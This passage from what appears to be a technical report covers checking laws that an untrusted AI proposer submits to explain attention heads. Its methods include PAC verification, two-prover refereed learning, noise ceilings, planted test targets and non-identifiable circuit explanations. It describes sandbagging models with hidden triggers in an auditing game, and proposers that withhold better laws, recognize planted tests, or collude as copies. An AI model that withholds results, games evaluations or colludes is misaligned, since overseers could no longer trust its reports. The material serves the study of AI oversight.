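A score measures only the submitted law, so a law can pass all the tests described so far and still be much worse than one the proposer found and withheld. Suppose the law for the attention head, with its terms for distance and repetition, explains 85% of the variation in the held-out scores. That may be the best any short formula can do, or the proposer may have left out a third term that would raise the figure to 93%. More samples would make the 85% estimate more precise but would not show which is true.

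### Proving that nothing much better exists

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, studied how an untrusted prover could show that its hypothesis is close to the best available. They call this *PAC verification*, after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard mathematical model of learning from examples. Users first choose a class H of hypotheses, such as all the laws that a certain grammar allows. L(h) is the share of cases that hypothesis h gets wrong, and L(H) is the lowest loss that members of H can reach. The verifier should accept h only if

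$$L(h) \le L(H) + \varepsilon$$

The verifier can draw random samples and question the prover. If the prover is honest, the verifier must output a hypothesis that meets this condition, with probability at least 1 − δ. If the prover is dishonest, however powerful it is, the verifier must either reject or output such a hypothesis, with probability at least 1 − δ.

PAC verification turns withholding into a problem of soundness. In an ordinary pipeline, a proposer can submit a mediocre law without making a false claim, but in PAC verification it also claims that no law in H is more than ε better. If it is withholding a law that is, the claim is false and the verifier will very probably reject it. Users still won't have the better law after a rejection, but they won't mistake the mediocre one for the best available.

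The verifier can estimate L(h) from a sample, using Hoeffding's inequality as before. L(H) is harder to estimate, and how much this matters depends on what users already know. If they know that H contains a near-perfect law, with a loss of at most ε/2, the verifier can test h alone and accept it if it gets at most a fraction 0.9ε of the samples wrong. This takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, however large H is. Finding a good law takes at least on the order of d/ε samples, where d is the *VC dimension* of H, the largest number of inputs on which the laws in H can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Since d can be arbitrarily large, there is no limit to how many times more samples finding a good law can take than checking one.

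A law with a loss below ε is within ε of the best, even if nobody knew beforehand that a near-perfect law existed. Knowing this beforehand matters when the proposer submits a law with a high loss. For example, if users built a small network from a known program, they know that a near-perfect description of it exists. If the proposer submits a description with a 15% loss, it has either missed the better one or withheld it.

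For an ordinary attention head, nobody knows L(H). Goldwasser and colleagues use the same figure to show why this is a problem. A hypothesis h with a 15% loss could be excellent or very poor compared with the rest of H, and its errors look the same in both cases. To tell these cases apart, the verifier needs evidence about every other member of H, which may be enormous.

### What the proof costs

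For some classes, a prover can supply a short form of that evidence, which Goldwasser and colleagues call a *certificate of loss*. Suppose users only want to predict whether the head's score for a pair of tokens is high or low, and H contains the rules of the form "high if the distance is at most t". The proposer submits the rule with t = 5, which is wrong for 20% of pairs. Its certificate identifies two groups of pairs, the 10% of all pairs that have low scores at distances up to 5 and another 10% that have high scores at larger distances. A rule with t of 5 or more gets all of the first group wrong, and a rule with a smaller t gets all of the second wrong. Every rule in H therefore has a loss of at least 10%, so a withheld rule could at most halve the error.

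Users can apply this argument without trusting the proposer, because they only have to check two percentages. This takes about 7,500 pairs from separate texts for a margin of two percentage points and 99% confidence.

Goldwasser and colleagues extended this idea to rules made of d thresholds, one for each stretch of the input range. As in the example, the guarantee allows the accepted rule up to twice the loss of the best one, plus ε. Checking the d certificates takes on the order of √d samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Learning a rule to the same standard without a prover takes on the order of d samples, so the allowance for extra loss does not explain the difference.

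Some functions are hard to learn from random examples but easy to learn by asking for the function's value at chosen inputs. Their next result shows that, for functions made up of a small number of simple periodic patterns, a verifier with only random examples can have the prover answer such questions. The verifier mixes in inputs whose answers it already knows, so it will probably catch a prover that lies often. Their third result shows that, for some classes of functions, verifying takes about as many samples as learning, even with a prover's help.

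Mutreja and Shafer (2023), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, proved that the saving is never more than quadratic. For any class with VC dimension d, the verifier needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. Their proof uses a situation much like sandbagging. Take d inputs on which H can produce every pattern of answers. Either the true answers are coin flips, in which case nothing in H beats a loss of 1/2, or they lean slightly towards some pattern, in which case a law in H has a loss of 1/2 − ε. A prover that wanted to hide the pattern would claim that the answers were coin flips. The verifier has to be able to tell these cases apart, and that alone takes √d/ε² samples. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.02, this is about 250,000, compared with 25 million for learning (both without constant factors).

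Later work has come close to this limit for some classes. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) reached it for rules that are true on any of k intervals, such as distances of 1 to 3 or 10 to 12. For rules built from k separate rectangles in a fixed number of dimensions, the paper's verifier still needs fewer samples than learning does, on the order of k^(6/7), ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε.

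Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, designed a protocol that works for any finite class. The verifier draws many inputs but measures the true answers for only a few of them, about 2,100 for ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01. It shuffles all the inputs and sends them to the prover without answers. The prover fills in the answers and names the law in H that fits them best. The verifier rejects if the prover gets any of the measured answers wrong. The prover can't tell which answers the verifier measured, so it can't safely falsify many of them. A further exchange convinces the verifier that no law in H fits the completed data noticeably better, without the verifier having to try them all.

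This would rule out withholding from any class that users can list, but an honest prover has to try every law in H. The grammar described earlier has 2⁷⁰ laws, which would take more than 37,000 years to try at a billion per second. A grammar small enough for the prover to search exhaustively may also be small enough for users to search themselves.

For rules that depend on only k of n yes-or-no variables, Gur and colleagues found a protocol with an efficient prover. The number of samples the verifier needs grows quickly with k but does not depend on n, so adding irrelevant candidate variables would not increase it. The protocol assumes that all inputs are equally likely, which is far from true of text.

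A proof that a score is correct does not show that the score is close to the best possible. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, let a model's owner prove the model's claimed accuracy to an auditor. To check the claim to within a gap g, the auditor draws on the order of 1/g² inputs but evaluates the model on only about 1/g of them, which is useful when each evaluation requires a human judge. But a proposer that withheld a better law could still give a valid proof of the worse law's score.

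### Two provers with opposed interests

Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, obtain stronger guarantees by using two provers. At least one is honest, but the learner does not know which. The learner has two models, h₀ and h₁, and wants to choose the one closer to the truth, f. Looking up a value of f may be expensive. For example, f might describe how proteins interact, so that each value requires a laboratory experiment. In the simplest version, the protocol goes as follows:

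1. The learner draws inputs at random and sends the same list to both provers.
2. Each prover reports the values of f, h₀ and h₁ for every input.
3. If the reports agree completely, the learner believes them, because one comes from an honest prover.
4. If they disagree, the learner picks a single value on which they differ and looks it up. It discards the whole report of the prover that got this value wrong and believes the other.
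5. The learner chooses the model with the smaller loss according to the report it believes.

Suppose h₀ is the distance-only law for the attention head and h₁ also includes repetition. The provers report the head's scores for a thousand pairs. For a word repeated five tokens back, one prover reports 1.5 and the other 4.5. The learner measures that pair and gets 4.5, so it knows the first prover is dishonest. It can accept the second prover's other 999 scores without measuring them. One measurement is enough because an honest prover never misreports a value. If the measurements were noisy, users would first have to decide how large a difference counts as a disagreement.

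Random inputs are not enough when the two models almost always agree. If they differ on one input in a billion, a sample of ordinary size will contain no such input. For this case, Canetti and colleagues have the provers establish totals, such as the number of inputs on which the models differ, by repeated halving. Suppose there are eight inputs and the models differ on two, one in each half. A dishonest prover claims three differences, two in the first half and one in the second. The learner asks the other prover which half's count is wrong, and it names the first. The dishonest prover must then divide its two claimed differences between inputs 1–2 and inputs 3–4. It claims one in each pair, although the models agree on both 3 and 4. The other prover names the second pair, the dishonest prover claims the difference is at input 3, and the learner checks that input and finds no difference.

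If a claimed total is false, the total claimed for at least one of its halves must also be false, so repeated halving always narrows the lie to a single input. A billion inputs take about 30 halvings. Once the learner can check totals, it can also draw a fair sample of the inputs on which the models differ, however rare. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the model it chooses has at most 1 + ε times the loss of the better one. For numerical errors, the factor is 3 + ε. In both cases the learner looks up at most one true value.

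In general, the provers may have to examine every possible input, and Canetti and colleagues show that this is unavoidable if the guarantee is to hold for any pair of models. The learner must also know how likely each input is and be able to look up the correct answer for any input it chooses. These conditions are easy to meet for an attention head, because users can draw texts from a fixed collection and measure any pair of tokens. But measuring takes so little compute that they could compare the two laws directly and would gain little from the provers.

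The protocol offers no protection if both provers are copies of the same model and hold back in the same way. They could agree on a false value, and the learner would look nothing up because it saw no disagreement. Measuring a few randomly chosen values would expose this if the false values were common. But the copies could also report every value truthfully and submit two laws that both leave out repetition. The learner would then correctly pick the better of two poor laws, because refereed learning compares only the models it receives and can't assess one that neither prover submitted.

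Competition helps only if each proposer gains by beating the other. Canetti and colleagues note that such protocols often seem to work even when neither prover is honest, provided their goals are opposed, and that a related protocol is used commercially with competing provers. They add that a prover has no incentive to improve its model by less than the verifier can detect. If users can only tell laws apart when their losses differ by more than 0.02, each proposer can withhold an improvement of 0.02 without putting itself at a disadvantage. Telling two copies of a model to compete does not give them opposed goals if they share an aim that they prioritize over winning.

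### Noise ceilings and reference predictors

No practical proof yet covers a real attention head, so users have to collect weaker evidence. It makes sense to start with tests that don't involve the proposer.

First, they can measure how much of the variation anyone could predict. If the same measurement gives slightly different results each time, no law can predict the differences. A head in a fixed network has very little noise of this kind, because running the same text twice gives almost the same scores. Suppose, however, that users save space by storing the scores in a coarse format that randomly rounds each one up or down. Two recordings of the same pair are then

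$$s_1 = u + e_1, \qquad s_2 = u + e_2$$

where u is the true score and the rounding errors e₁ and e₂ average zero and are unrelated to u and to each other. Their covariance is the variance of u, so the correlation between the recordings is

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{\mathrm{Var}(u) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

The *noise ceiling* is the largest share of the variation in a single recording that any explanation can account for. If users record everything twice and the two recordings have a correlation of 0.97, the ceiling is 97%. Errors that repeat, such as a bug that always records the wrong token, do not lower the correlation, so users have to look for them separately.

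Next, they fit a *reference predictor*, a flexible model trained on the same data to show how much of it can be predicted at all. It could be a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, and nobody has to understand it. Users should train it themselves and test it on the same held-out texts as the law. Suppose it explains 95% of the variation. The most that any predictor could explain is then between 95% and 97%, and the law, at 85%, leaves ten to twelve percentage points unexplained. In relative terms, it captures about 88% of what the ceiling allows. (Economists call a similar ratio the completeness of a model, which has nothing to do with the completeness of a scorer.)

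The gap does not prove sandbagging. An honest proposer may have missed a better law, as proposers often do. The optimizer may also have fitted the law's constants badly, or the grammar may not allow the missing term.

The gap also does not prove that a better compact law exists. The reference predictor may use hundreds of thousands of parameters to store small adjustments for particular pairs of words. If the ten points come from thousands of such adjustments, no short formula can capture them, and a proposer that submitted the 85% law has withheld nothing important.

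One way to find out where the gap comes from is to fit the reference predictor twice, once with only the variables that the law uses and once with everything known about the two tokens. If distance and repetition alone give 86% and the full set gives 95%, the law makes nearly the best possible use of its two variables, and the missing information is in the other variables. If distance and repetition alone give 95%, the law has the right variables but the wrong form.

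In the first case, users can compare the errors of the law and the full predictor on different kinds of pairs. Suppose most of the difference comes from pairs whose earlier token is a full stop. Users can add a term c·p, where p is 1 for those pairs and 0 otherwise, and refit the law. If the refitted law explains 93% on fresh texts, a better compact law existed. The proposer may have withheld or overlooked it, but users now have it either way.

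A small gap is more reassuring. If the law had explained 94%, no withheld law could have improved the fit on these texts by more than three points. This limit depends only on the noise ceiling, so it holds even if the reference predictor is poor. It applies only to texts like those measured, and it doesn't rule out another law that fits equally well but means something different.

### Searching without the proposer

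The next test is the numerical search described earlier, which uses no language model and only variables that the users have listed. If it finds a better law than the proposer's, users can keep that law and ask why the proposer missed it. If it finds nothing better, this is weak evidence that the proposer was not holding back, and the evidence is especially weak on hard problems.

This comparison has a formal counterpart. Since many algorithms that people use come with no guarantee of being near the best in a class, Mutreja and Shafer define a version of PAC verification in which h only has to be about as good as the output of a named algorithm A:

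$$L(h) \le E[L(h_A)] + \varepsilon$$

Here h_A is the hypothesis that A would produce, and the average is over A's random choices. Users with the resources to run A can do so and keep the better of the two laws. Others may be able to check someone else's run. Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, consider algorithms that access the data only through averages, such as the average loss of a candidate formula. Whoever runs the algorithm publishes the averages it received. Anyone can then replay the run with these averages and check them all against their own data.

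Replaying takes much less data than the original run. An algorithm that asks k questions, each depending on the earlier answers, needs on the order of √k samples, but a reader needs only on the order of log k, because the published answers have already fixed the questions. Proposals fixed in advance have the same advantage over adaptive ones, and the formula for them gives about 23,900 samples for a million questions, a margin of 0.02 and 99% confidence. If the check succeeds, the result is valid for the reader's data, even if the original run used data of another kind. The replay takes about as much computation as the original, and the algorithm must work whenever the answers are accurate to within the margin. Algorithms that make random choices, such as evolutionary searches, need extra conditions and a cryptographic assumption.

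Neither kind of check can reveal a law that A would have missed. To find such a law, users need other capable proposers that are as unrelated as possible, ideally from different developers and with no shared memory or log through which they could coordinate. Even then, the proposers may share blind spots or reasons to hold back if they learned from much of the same text or from each other's outputs.

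Comparing several proposers is most informative when they all work on many heads. Suppose proposer B finds good laws for 50 heads, and proposer A finds equally good ones for 35 of them, a 70% success rate on heads known to have a good law. If a third, generally weaker proposer succeeds on 48 of the 50, A's 15 misses look suspicious, and users should check whether the missed heads have something in common, such as responding to names. If all three proposers miss the same heads, the comparison cannot show whether those heads have no compact law or all three proposers withheld one.

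### Planting known laws

Users can also test the proposer on targets whose laws they chose themselves. The simplest way to make one is to replace a head's recorded scores with the values of a formula plus realistic errors. Users then mix these planted targets with the real ones and count how many of the planted laws the proposer finds.

The share of planted laws that the proposer finds is an estimate of its success rate, which is needed to interpret a search that finds nothing. If the proposer finds 48 of 60 planted laws, its estimated success rate is 80%, with a standard error of about five percentage points.

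Planted laws can also expose withholding. Suppose the proposer withholds its result on a random 5% of targets and would otherwise find every planted law. The probability that it withholds none of 60 planted laws is

$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$$

so it escapes detection about 4.6% of the time. A proposer that withholds on 1% of targets would require about 300 planted laws for a similar chance of detection.

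The calculation assumes that every missed law was withheld, so the planted laws have to be easy enough for any honest proposer to find. With harder laws, even an honest proposer will miss some. If it misses 20%, an equally capable proposer that withholds 5% of the laws it finds will miss 24%. To detect this difference 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, users would need about 650 planted laws and would have to know the honest miss rate beforehand. A proposer that withholds only difficult laws is therefore much harder to catch.

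A more serious weakness is that the proposer may recognize the planted targets and do its best on those. If it recognizes half of them, its chance of passing all 60 tests rises from 4.6% to 22%, and if it recognizes 90%, to 74%. If it recognizes all of them, it passes every time and the test provides no evidence. This concern is realistic. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which leading models noticed they were being evaluated and behaved differently as a result.

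A proposer may be able to recognize a planted target, for example because its constants are round numbers or its errors are more regular than a real head's. Users can make the errors realistic by taking them from the reference predictor's errors on a real head. A proposer with access to the network can also compute the true scores and find that the planted ones don't match, so users must either deny it that access or change the network so that the head really follows the planted law. They can then train a classifier to separate planted from real targets and ask another language model to do the same. A success rate well above chance means that the planted targets are recognizable, but a rate close to chance is only moderately reassuring, because the proposer may detect something that the classifier did not.

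Random planting also works only against a proposer that withholds at random. A proposer that withholds only the law of one important head will pass the test unless some planted targets look important in the same way.

### Auditing games and training on demonstrations

In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, testers faced models built to mislead them. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on hacking challenges. The red team had trained both to imitate a much smaller model, so their mistakes looked like a weak model's rather than deliberate errors. It also gave two of the three benign models odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning, to draw suspicion.

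The testers, or blue team, first spent up to 160 working hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, a sandbagger called Oak. They suspected all three benign models and concluded that Cedar, the other sandbagger, was the only one fit for use. In a second phase of up to 80 hours, they could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. They caught Cedar and stopped suspecting one benign model, but they no longer flagged Oak.

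The training worked better than this result suggests. After training on a single correct answer to a question from the evaluation, both sandbagging models performed at their full ability. The blue team had run out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges and learned only after the game that it worked. Training on other tasks did not have this effect. Some benign models also improved after training on a correct answer, so improvement did not prove sandbagging, which is easier to remove this way than to detect.

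Someone who wants a better law may only need to stop the proposer from holding back. They could train the proposer on an example of a head paired with its best law, then see whether it finds better laws for other heads. Better laws would be useful whether the proposer had been holding back or had merely been unskilled. Taylor and colleagues' results may not carry over fully. Their tasks had clear correct answers, and they warn that models with a built-in trigger may be easier to restore than models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

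Correct demonstrations are also scarce when the law is unknown. In the game, the blue team could take them from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, but users of the most capable proposer available have no stronger model to ask. They can't write the demonstrations themselves, because they don't yet know the law they are searching for. If they use a mediocre law as the example, they may teach the proposer that they want mediocre laws. Planted laws provide any number of correct examples, but training on other tasks did not help in the game. A proposer that can tell planted targets from real ones may therefore improve only on the planted ones.

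The best available demonstrations are probably real heads for which some law comes close to the noise ceiling. If a law explains 96% of the variation and the ceiling is 97%, no withheld law can fit those texts much better, so users can treat the law they have as a correct answer even if they don't trust the proposer that found it. These heads are likely to be the simplest, and training on them may do little for heads where the best known law falls well below the ceiling.

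## Separating explanations that fit equally well

A law that comes close to the noise ceiling leaves no room for a much better one, but there may still be a different law that fits just as well. Let f and g be two laws, x₁ to xₙ the scored inputs and s₁ to sₙ the measurements. A data-fit score S is a function of the predictions and the measurements, so

$$f(x_i) = g(x_i) \text{ for all } i \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; S\big(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n);\, s_1,\dots,s_n\big) = S\big(g(x_1),\dots,g(x_n);\, s_1,\dots,s_n\big)$$

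because S receives the same numbers in both cases. This is true of squared error, correlation and every other measure of fit. The pipeline will accept whichever of the two laws someone submits, so the proposer makes the choice, and a hostile proposer will submit the one it wants people to believe. When several explanations fit all the available evidence equally well, the situation is one of *non-identifiability*.

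In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) proves a general version for any evaluator, human or machine. If an evaluator cannot tell two things apart, anything it computes about them, such as a verdict or a warning, must be the same for both. So if one system copies another's behavior exactly, an evaluator that observes only behavior cannot tell which system it is testing. Similarly, a data-fit score depends only on a law's predictions, so it cannot distinguish two laws that make the same predictions.

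More data of the same kind cannot separate explanations that imply the same observations. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that even perfect knowledge of how the observations are distributed would not be enough to choose between them. Users can then have a reliable forecast without knowing which explanation is true.

### Repetition or capitalization

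Suppose users recorded the attention head's scores on very short stories, each about one named person, and kept only pairs of nouns. The only noun that ever occurs twice in a story is the person's name. Let c be 1 if both tokens are capitalized names and 0 otherwise. In every recorded pair c equals r, the variable for repetition, so these two laws make identical predictions:

$$\hat{s} = a\,e^{-d/\tau} + b\,r \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat{s} = a\,e^{-d/\tau} + b\,c$$

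Held-out stories from the same collection have the same coincidence, so both laws pass the held-out test. Infinitely many other laws pass too. A law could include both variables and their product:

$$\hat{s} = a\,e^{-d/\tau} + b_1 r + b_2 c + b_3\, rc$$

In the stories, r, c and rc are always equal, so the data determine only the sum of b₁, b₂ and b₃. If the sum is 3, a proposer can choose any three values that add up to 3 without changing the fit.

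New inputs break the tie if they make r and c differ. Two kinds of word pairs do this, a repeated ordinary noun and two different names. The table gives the predicted scores at a distance of five tokens, with the same constants as before (a = 4, τ = 5 and a bonus of 3). The second-to-last column is for a law that gives the bonus only when both conditions hold, and the last column is for a law that gives it when at least one does.

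| Pair | Repetition | Capitalization | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, Anna | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| river, bread | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| river, river | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Anna, Tom | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Users need both kinds of pairs. If "river, river" scores 4.5, the capitalization law is wrong, but the head might still respond to either repetition or capitalization alone. Only pairs like "Anna, Tom", which are capitalized but not repeated, can test that.

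Separating the laws takes very little data. Their predictions differ by 3 on these pairs, so under the capped loss used earlier, a wrong law has a loss of about 1 and the right one a loss near 0. By the sampling formula, 15 texts of each kind are enough to separate all four laws with 99% confidence. But the texts have to be chosen for this purpose, because such pairs may be too rare in a general sample to affect the average.

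### Choosing the new inputs

The proposer must not choose these texts. Suppose the head responds to repetition, but an adversarial proposer offers capitalization as the explanation. If asked for a harder test, it could supply 500 longer stories from another publisher, full of unusual names but still with one person in each. Both laws would pass, so the test could not refute the false one, yet users would become more confident in it.

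Users can calculate which texts would better separate the accepted law from rival explanations. They list every variable they can compute from the text, swap each one in turn into the accepted law, refit the constants and keep the versions that score about as well as the original. For each of these rivals, they search a large collection for pairs on which its predictions differ most from the accepted law's, then measure the head on a random sample of those pairs. If the collection has no such pairs, they can create some by editing text, for example by putting the names in lower case. Edited text is a weaker test because the head may behave unusually on text unlike the model's training data.

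The proposer can safely suggest rival laws, because each one only adds a comparison. But rivals may still exist even if it suggests none.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied whether language models process rare words differently from common ones. Rare words are more often capitalized and tend to be longer, so either property, rather than rarity, could have caused a difference. They therefore used only lowercase words and matched the lengths. Only 97 words remained in the rarest group, so they had to exclude it from the main analysis.

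### Interventions inside the network

People who study a neural network can change values inside it and see what happens, which scientists often cannot do with natural systems. These *interventions* can separate explanations that agree on every ordinary input, but sometimes several explanations pass the same kind of test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Two components, A and B, each copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. One explanation is that A alone produces the output, and the output does stay correct when B is switched off. The same kind of test also supports the explanation that B alone produces the output, and the explanation that both do.

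Forcing A to 1 while X is 0 changes the output to 1. If only B mattered, the output would have stayed at 0, so this test rules out the explanation with B alone. Forcing B to 1 rules out the explanation with A alone in the same way, leaving only the explanation with both components. The paper also proves that adding tests can never enlarge the set of tied explanations, provided that some available explanation passes them all. It adds that in large networks nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the tied explanations.

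For the attention head, an intervention could separate two mechanisms behind the same formula. The head might compare the two words itself, or it might read a record, made by an earlier component, of where each word last occurred. Both mechanisms predict the same scores on every text. If erasing the record removes the bonus for repetition, the head was relying on the record. If the bonus remains, the result is less clear, because other components sometimes compensate for a missing one.

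Interventions can leave more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute *exclusive or*, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and they searched it in two ways.

One search started from *circuits*, meaning parts of the network that might do the task alone. It tested every circuit by deleting the rest of the network and kept those that still gave the right answer every time. For each of these, it went through the neurons layer by layer and listed every way to interpret them as logic gates (such as AND and OR) that matched the recorded values.

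In the other search, they started from two formulas for exclusive or and looked for groups of neurons that held each formula's intermediate results. They tested these by intervention, which meant running the network on one input, recording the values of some neurons, pasting those values into a run on another input, and checking whether the output changed as the formula predicted. A formula is perfectly aligned with the network if its predictions hold for every pair of inputs.

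| What they counted | Test | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Gives every answer correctly alone | 85 |
| Interpretations per circuit | Matches the recorded values | 536 on average |
| Formulas | Perfect alignment under interventions | 2 of the 2 tried |
| Places where a formula fits | Perfect alignment under interventions | 159 |

More than one formula, and more than one location in the network, therefore fit the results of the interventions equally well. In another network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 formulas up to a set depth, and four passed.

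As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that fit equally well rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that began with formulas. No network had only one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers but still left explanations that fit equally well.

These counts overstate the disagreement. For one circuit, Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations, two of which differ only in what a single neuron does. That neuron receives signals from two others, P and Q. P is on unless both bits are 1, and Q is on only when both bits are 0. In one interpretation the neuron is on if P or Q is on, and in the other it copies P. The two interpretations differ only when Q is on and P is off, which no input can produce because the bits would have to be both 0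 and both 1. A researcher could force that combination with an intervention, but the search that began with circuits did not use interventions. The ties between formulas are stronger evidence because those formulas had passed the interventions.

### Many circuits, possibly one mechanism

In larger networks, too, many different circuits can pass the same test, but they may all be partial descriptions of one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied this in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a sequence of five words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the same five words again, and the model had to produce the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of them. A program removed connections between components if doing so hardly changed the output, and the remaining connections formed the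 circuit. Three runs for each of the five word-frequency conditions in each model produced 75 circuits.

Circuits from different bands shared between 37% and 76% of their connections, depending on the model. Repeated runs on the same band overlapped only one to three percentage points more, so the differences between bands are weak evidence that the models handle rare and common words differently. The bands' circuits were also nearly interchangeable in use. Bayat Makou and colleagues added the connections that appeared in only one band's circuit to a core common to all five conditions. On average, this improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on the band the connections came from. In the four larger models, they also pasted internal values from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. The output followed the pasted values at least 94% of the time, about as often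 as when both prompts came from the same band.

They conclude that the program was sampling from many interchangeable circuits for the same computation, and a control experiment supports this. They trained small networks to follow two rules, confirmed separately that six of the networks used different components for each rule, and repeated the analysis. The circuits for the two rules shared only 21% of their connections, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. So the method can detect two mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

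The study gives good reason not to count each circuit as a separate mechanism, but it does not prove that there is only one mechanism. Two mechanisms that gave the same outputs on all these prompts and interventions would have looked like one. The analysis also covered only connections between whole components, so it could have missed differences at particular word positions or within a component. On a second task, matching verbs to their subjects, the researchers again found different circuits that worked across bands, but they did not repeat the pasting experiment.

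Lenient scoring creates more ties. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, even those the program did not select. When Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the common core this way, its accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. A circuit that is missing most of its necessary connections can then score about as well as a complete one. Users can avoid these ties by scoring only what the proposer submitted.

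### Data from a shifted distribution

Another way to break a tie is to score both explanations on a different kind of data. *Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests equation-finding methods on ordinary test data and on data from a shifted distribution. On one oscillator problem, two of the methods had the same error on the ordinary data, 0.00401. On the shifted data, one had an error of 0.048, so its equation was still useful, but the other's error of 0.54 was little better than guessing.

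Testing on shifted data can also hide a difference between methods. On a bacterial growth problem, LLM-SR's error on ordinary data was about a quarter of another method's (0.0046 against 0.018), but both had an error of about 0.022 on shifted data. As with the final test set described earlier, shifted data helps only if it removes the coincidence that made the result misleading. News articles would do this for the attention head, since they mention several people and repeat ordinary nouns.

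Users may also know something about the answer that isn't in the data. Xiao and colleagues turn such knowledge into small programs that check each equation, for example by testing whether it predicts that bacteria stop growing at extreme temperatures. A language model drafts these constraints and human experts decide which are valid. This human check is essential when the proposer is untrusted, because a false constraint could exclude the true law. The approach is less useful for explaining an attention head, because people usually know little about it beforehand.

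### Preferring the shorter formula

Many pipelines settle ties in favor of the simpler explanation. Under Li and colleagues' selection rule, for example, length alone decides an exact tie.

*Description length* is the number of bits needed to write an explanation in a fixed code. In the earlier sixteen-symbol grammar, each symbol takes 4 bits. Let u and v be the two words, and let name(u) be 1 if u is a capitalized name. The two laws have the same distance term and constants, so their lengths differ only in the variable that determines the bonus. If the grammar includes "=", repetition is written u = v, which takes three symbols. Capitalization is written name(u) × name(v), which takes five, not counting brackets.

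If we replace "=" with "≤", which compares words alphabetically, repetition becomes (u ≤ v) × (v ≤ u), which has seven symbols. This works because two words are the same if neither comes after the other.

| Operator allowed | Repetition | Capitalization | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| = | 12 bits | 20 bits | Repetition |
| ≤ | 28 bits | 20 bits | Capitalization |

The two grammars can express the same laws, and neither law's predictions have changed. A common rule for preferring shorter explanations halves an explanation's plausibility for each additional bit. Under this rule, the 8-bit differences give odds of 256 to 1 for repetition in one grammar and 256 to 1 against it in the other. The choice of operators matters less for long explanations, because a missing operator can be defined once and reused, but a ten-symbol law is too short to benefit.

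If a proposer can choose the operators, as Xie and colleagues' search controller partly could, it can decide which of two equally well-fitting laws counts as shorter, and so wins, without changing either law's predictions. Users should fix the list of operators before the search, then check whether the winner is still shorter under another reasonable list. If it isn't, they should treat the laws as tied.

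Even a well-chosen preference for simplicity can fail. In the example with components A and B, two explanations tie for simplest. Each names one component and is wrong about what happens when someone forces the other to 1. Méloux and colleagues also found that choosing the sparsest circuit did not leave a single explanation. Short laws are still worth preferring because they are easier to check for hidden exceptions, but being shorter is not evidence that a law is the true one.

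### When a tie does no harm

Méloux and colleagues discuss the argument that an explanation need not be unique if it is good enough for its purpose. This is true whenever all the explanations that fit equally well would lead to the same decision.

Some laws are tied because they are the same function written in different forms. For example, e^(−d/5) equals 2^(−d/3.47), apart from rounding, so the proposer can submit either one. The repetition and capitalization laws are different functions, but they give the same numbers on more stories of the same kind, so the tie is harmless for someone who only wants to predict the head's scores on such stories or replace the head with a formula when the model reads them.

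The tie matters once someone applies either law to news articles, where the two laws predict 1.5 and 4.5 for "Anna, Tom". It also matters for editing the model. An engineer who believed the capitalization law might try to change the head's behavior by making it ignore capital letters, which would do nothing if the head responds to repetition. The tie also leaves open what the head does not respond to, since the two laws contradict each other on this.

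Ties also matter when an explanation serves as an official account of how a system works, because a company could file whichever version suited it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines how non-identifiability affects explanations filed with regulators. It varies seven choices in circuit analysis, traces their effects on a regulatory statement, and concludes that the evidence is not robust to reasonable changes in method.

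Research papers rarely help readers see such ties. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten papers that made causal claims about the inner workings of networks. None had a section stating the assumptions under which its evidence would support its explanation over others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the tied explanations instead of just one. For the attention head, users who have only the stories can report that the score rises by 3 when both tokens are the same capitalized name, since all the tied laws have this in common.

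## Judging claims that the scored data do not reach

Proposers rarely submit a formula alone. Suppose the law for the attention head comes with this note: "The head follows this law on every text. It looks for nearby words and for earlier copies of the current word. It does nothing else, so it has no bearing on whether the model is safe." Users can separate tied laws by scoring them on new inputs, but a data-fit score can't settle everything in this note. "Every text" includes texts too rare to appear in a sample. The score only compares ŝ with s, so it can't test the note's other claims about what the head's activity means, what else the head does and what follows for safety.

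### Behavior too rare to sample

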